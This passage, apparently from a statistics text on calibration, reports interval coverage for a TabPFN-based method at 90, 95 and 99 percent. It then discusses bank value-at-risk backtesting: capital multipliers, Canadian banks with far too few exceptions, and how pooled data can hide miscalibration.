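A model can be conservative at the levels someone checked and overconfident at the level someone uses. Ye, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?*, tested several ways of building confidence intervals for a regression function, the average outcome at a given input, rather than for single outcomes. One method simulates possible further data from TabPFN and looks at how much the estimated function varies. On a set of deliberately difficult simulated problems, its intervals had these coverages:

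| Nominal level | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All difficult problems | 95.6% | 97.3% | 98.7% |
| Problems with almost no noise | 93.2% | 95.4% | 97.4% |
| Model B with Student-t errors | 94.8% | 96.7% | 98.4% |

On the problems with almost no noise, the 99 percent intervals missed 2.6 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. This may be partly because the method built its intervals from only 50 simulated sequences, which is too few to estimate extreme quantiles well.

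The last row is a calculation for model B with the Student-t errors from the earlier coverage example. The pattern is almost the same. B's extra 10 percent of width is more than enough at the 90 percent level but does not make up for the heavy tails at 99 percent. A user who chose model B to avoid rare, serious misses would find that its 99 percent intervals miss more than 1 percent of the time, so coverage has to be checked at the level the user cares about. Checking it at 99 percent takes a lot of data. With 1,000 test points, a calibrated model has 10 misses on average, and anything from 4 to 16 is unremarkable.

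### Bank value-at-risk

Banking regulators have applied a one-sided standard to real forecasts for years. A bank's 99 percent value-at-risk is the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Each day with a larger loss counts as an exception, and about 2.5 exceptions are normal in a year of 250 trading days. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, explains that the capital a bank must hold is its value-at-risk times a multiplier that depends on its exceptions over the past year. The multiplier is 3.00 for zero to four exceptions, so having too few does not change it. It rises in steps from 3.40 for five exceptions to 4.00 for ten or more.

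The multiplier alone does not give a bank an incentive to overstate risk, because a higher value-at-risk also directly raises its capital requirement. If daily results are normal and independent, a bank with a correct value-at-risk has an average multiplier of 3.05. Overstating value-at-risk by 10 percent lowers the average multiplier to just over 3.00 but raises the capital requirement by about 8 percent. If the bank understates it by 10 percent, the average multiplier rises to 3.26, and the requirement still falls by about 4 percent.

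Some banks still overstated their risk. In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Perignon, Deng and Wang (2008) collected daily figures for the six largest Canadian commercial banks. They found 2 exceptions in 7,354 trading days, compared with the roughly 74 expected from a correct 99 percent value-at-risk. If losses are normally distributed, this corresponds to overstating the standard deviation by about 50 percent. The multiplier does not explain such a large margin. The banks may have feared other consequences of an exception, such as closer attention from supervisors.

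Part of the apparent caution may come from the test itself. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) report that a large fraction of US and international banks compare their value-at-risk with profits that include fees, commissions and revenue from intraday trading. Value-at-risk does not cover this income, which can offset trading losses and hide exceptions. They find that this can let a misspecified risk model pass the test, so a bank with very few exceptions is not necessarily conservative.

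One year of results also can't show whether a bank overstates its risk. A bank with a correct value-at-risk has no exceptions in about 8 percent of years, so a regulator who penalised banks for having none would often penalise accurate ones. Detecting overstatement takes several years of data or several banks together, as in the Canadian study.

Pooling can hide miscalibration. Begley and colleagues studied 15 large international banks from 2002 to 2012 and counted an average of 0.62 exceptions per quarter. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a correct 99 percent value-at-risk would give about 0.63. On average, then, the banks were almost perfectly calibrated. But the study also found that a bank had substantially more exceptions in the quarter after its equity fell, particularly when risk in the whole financial system was high.
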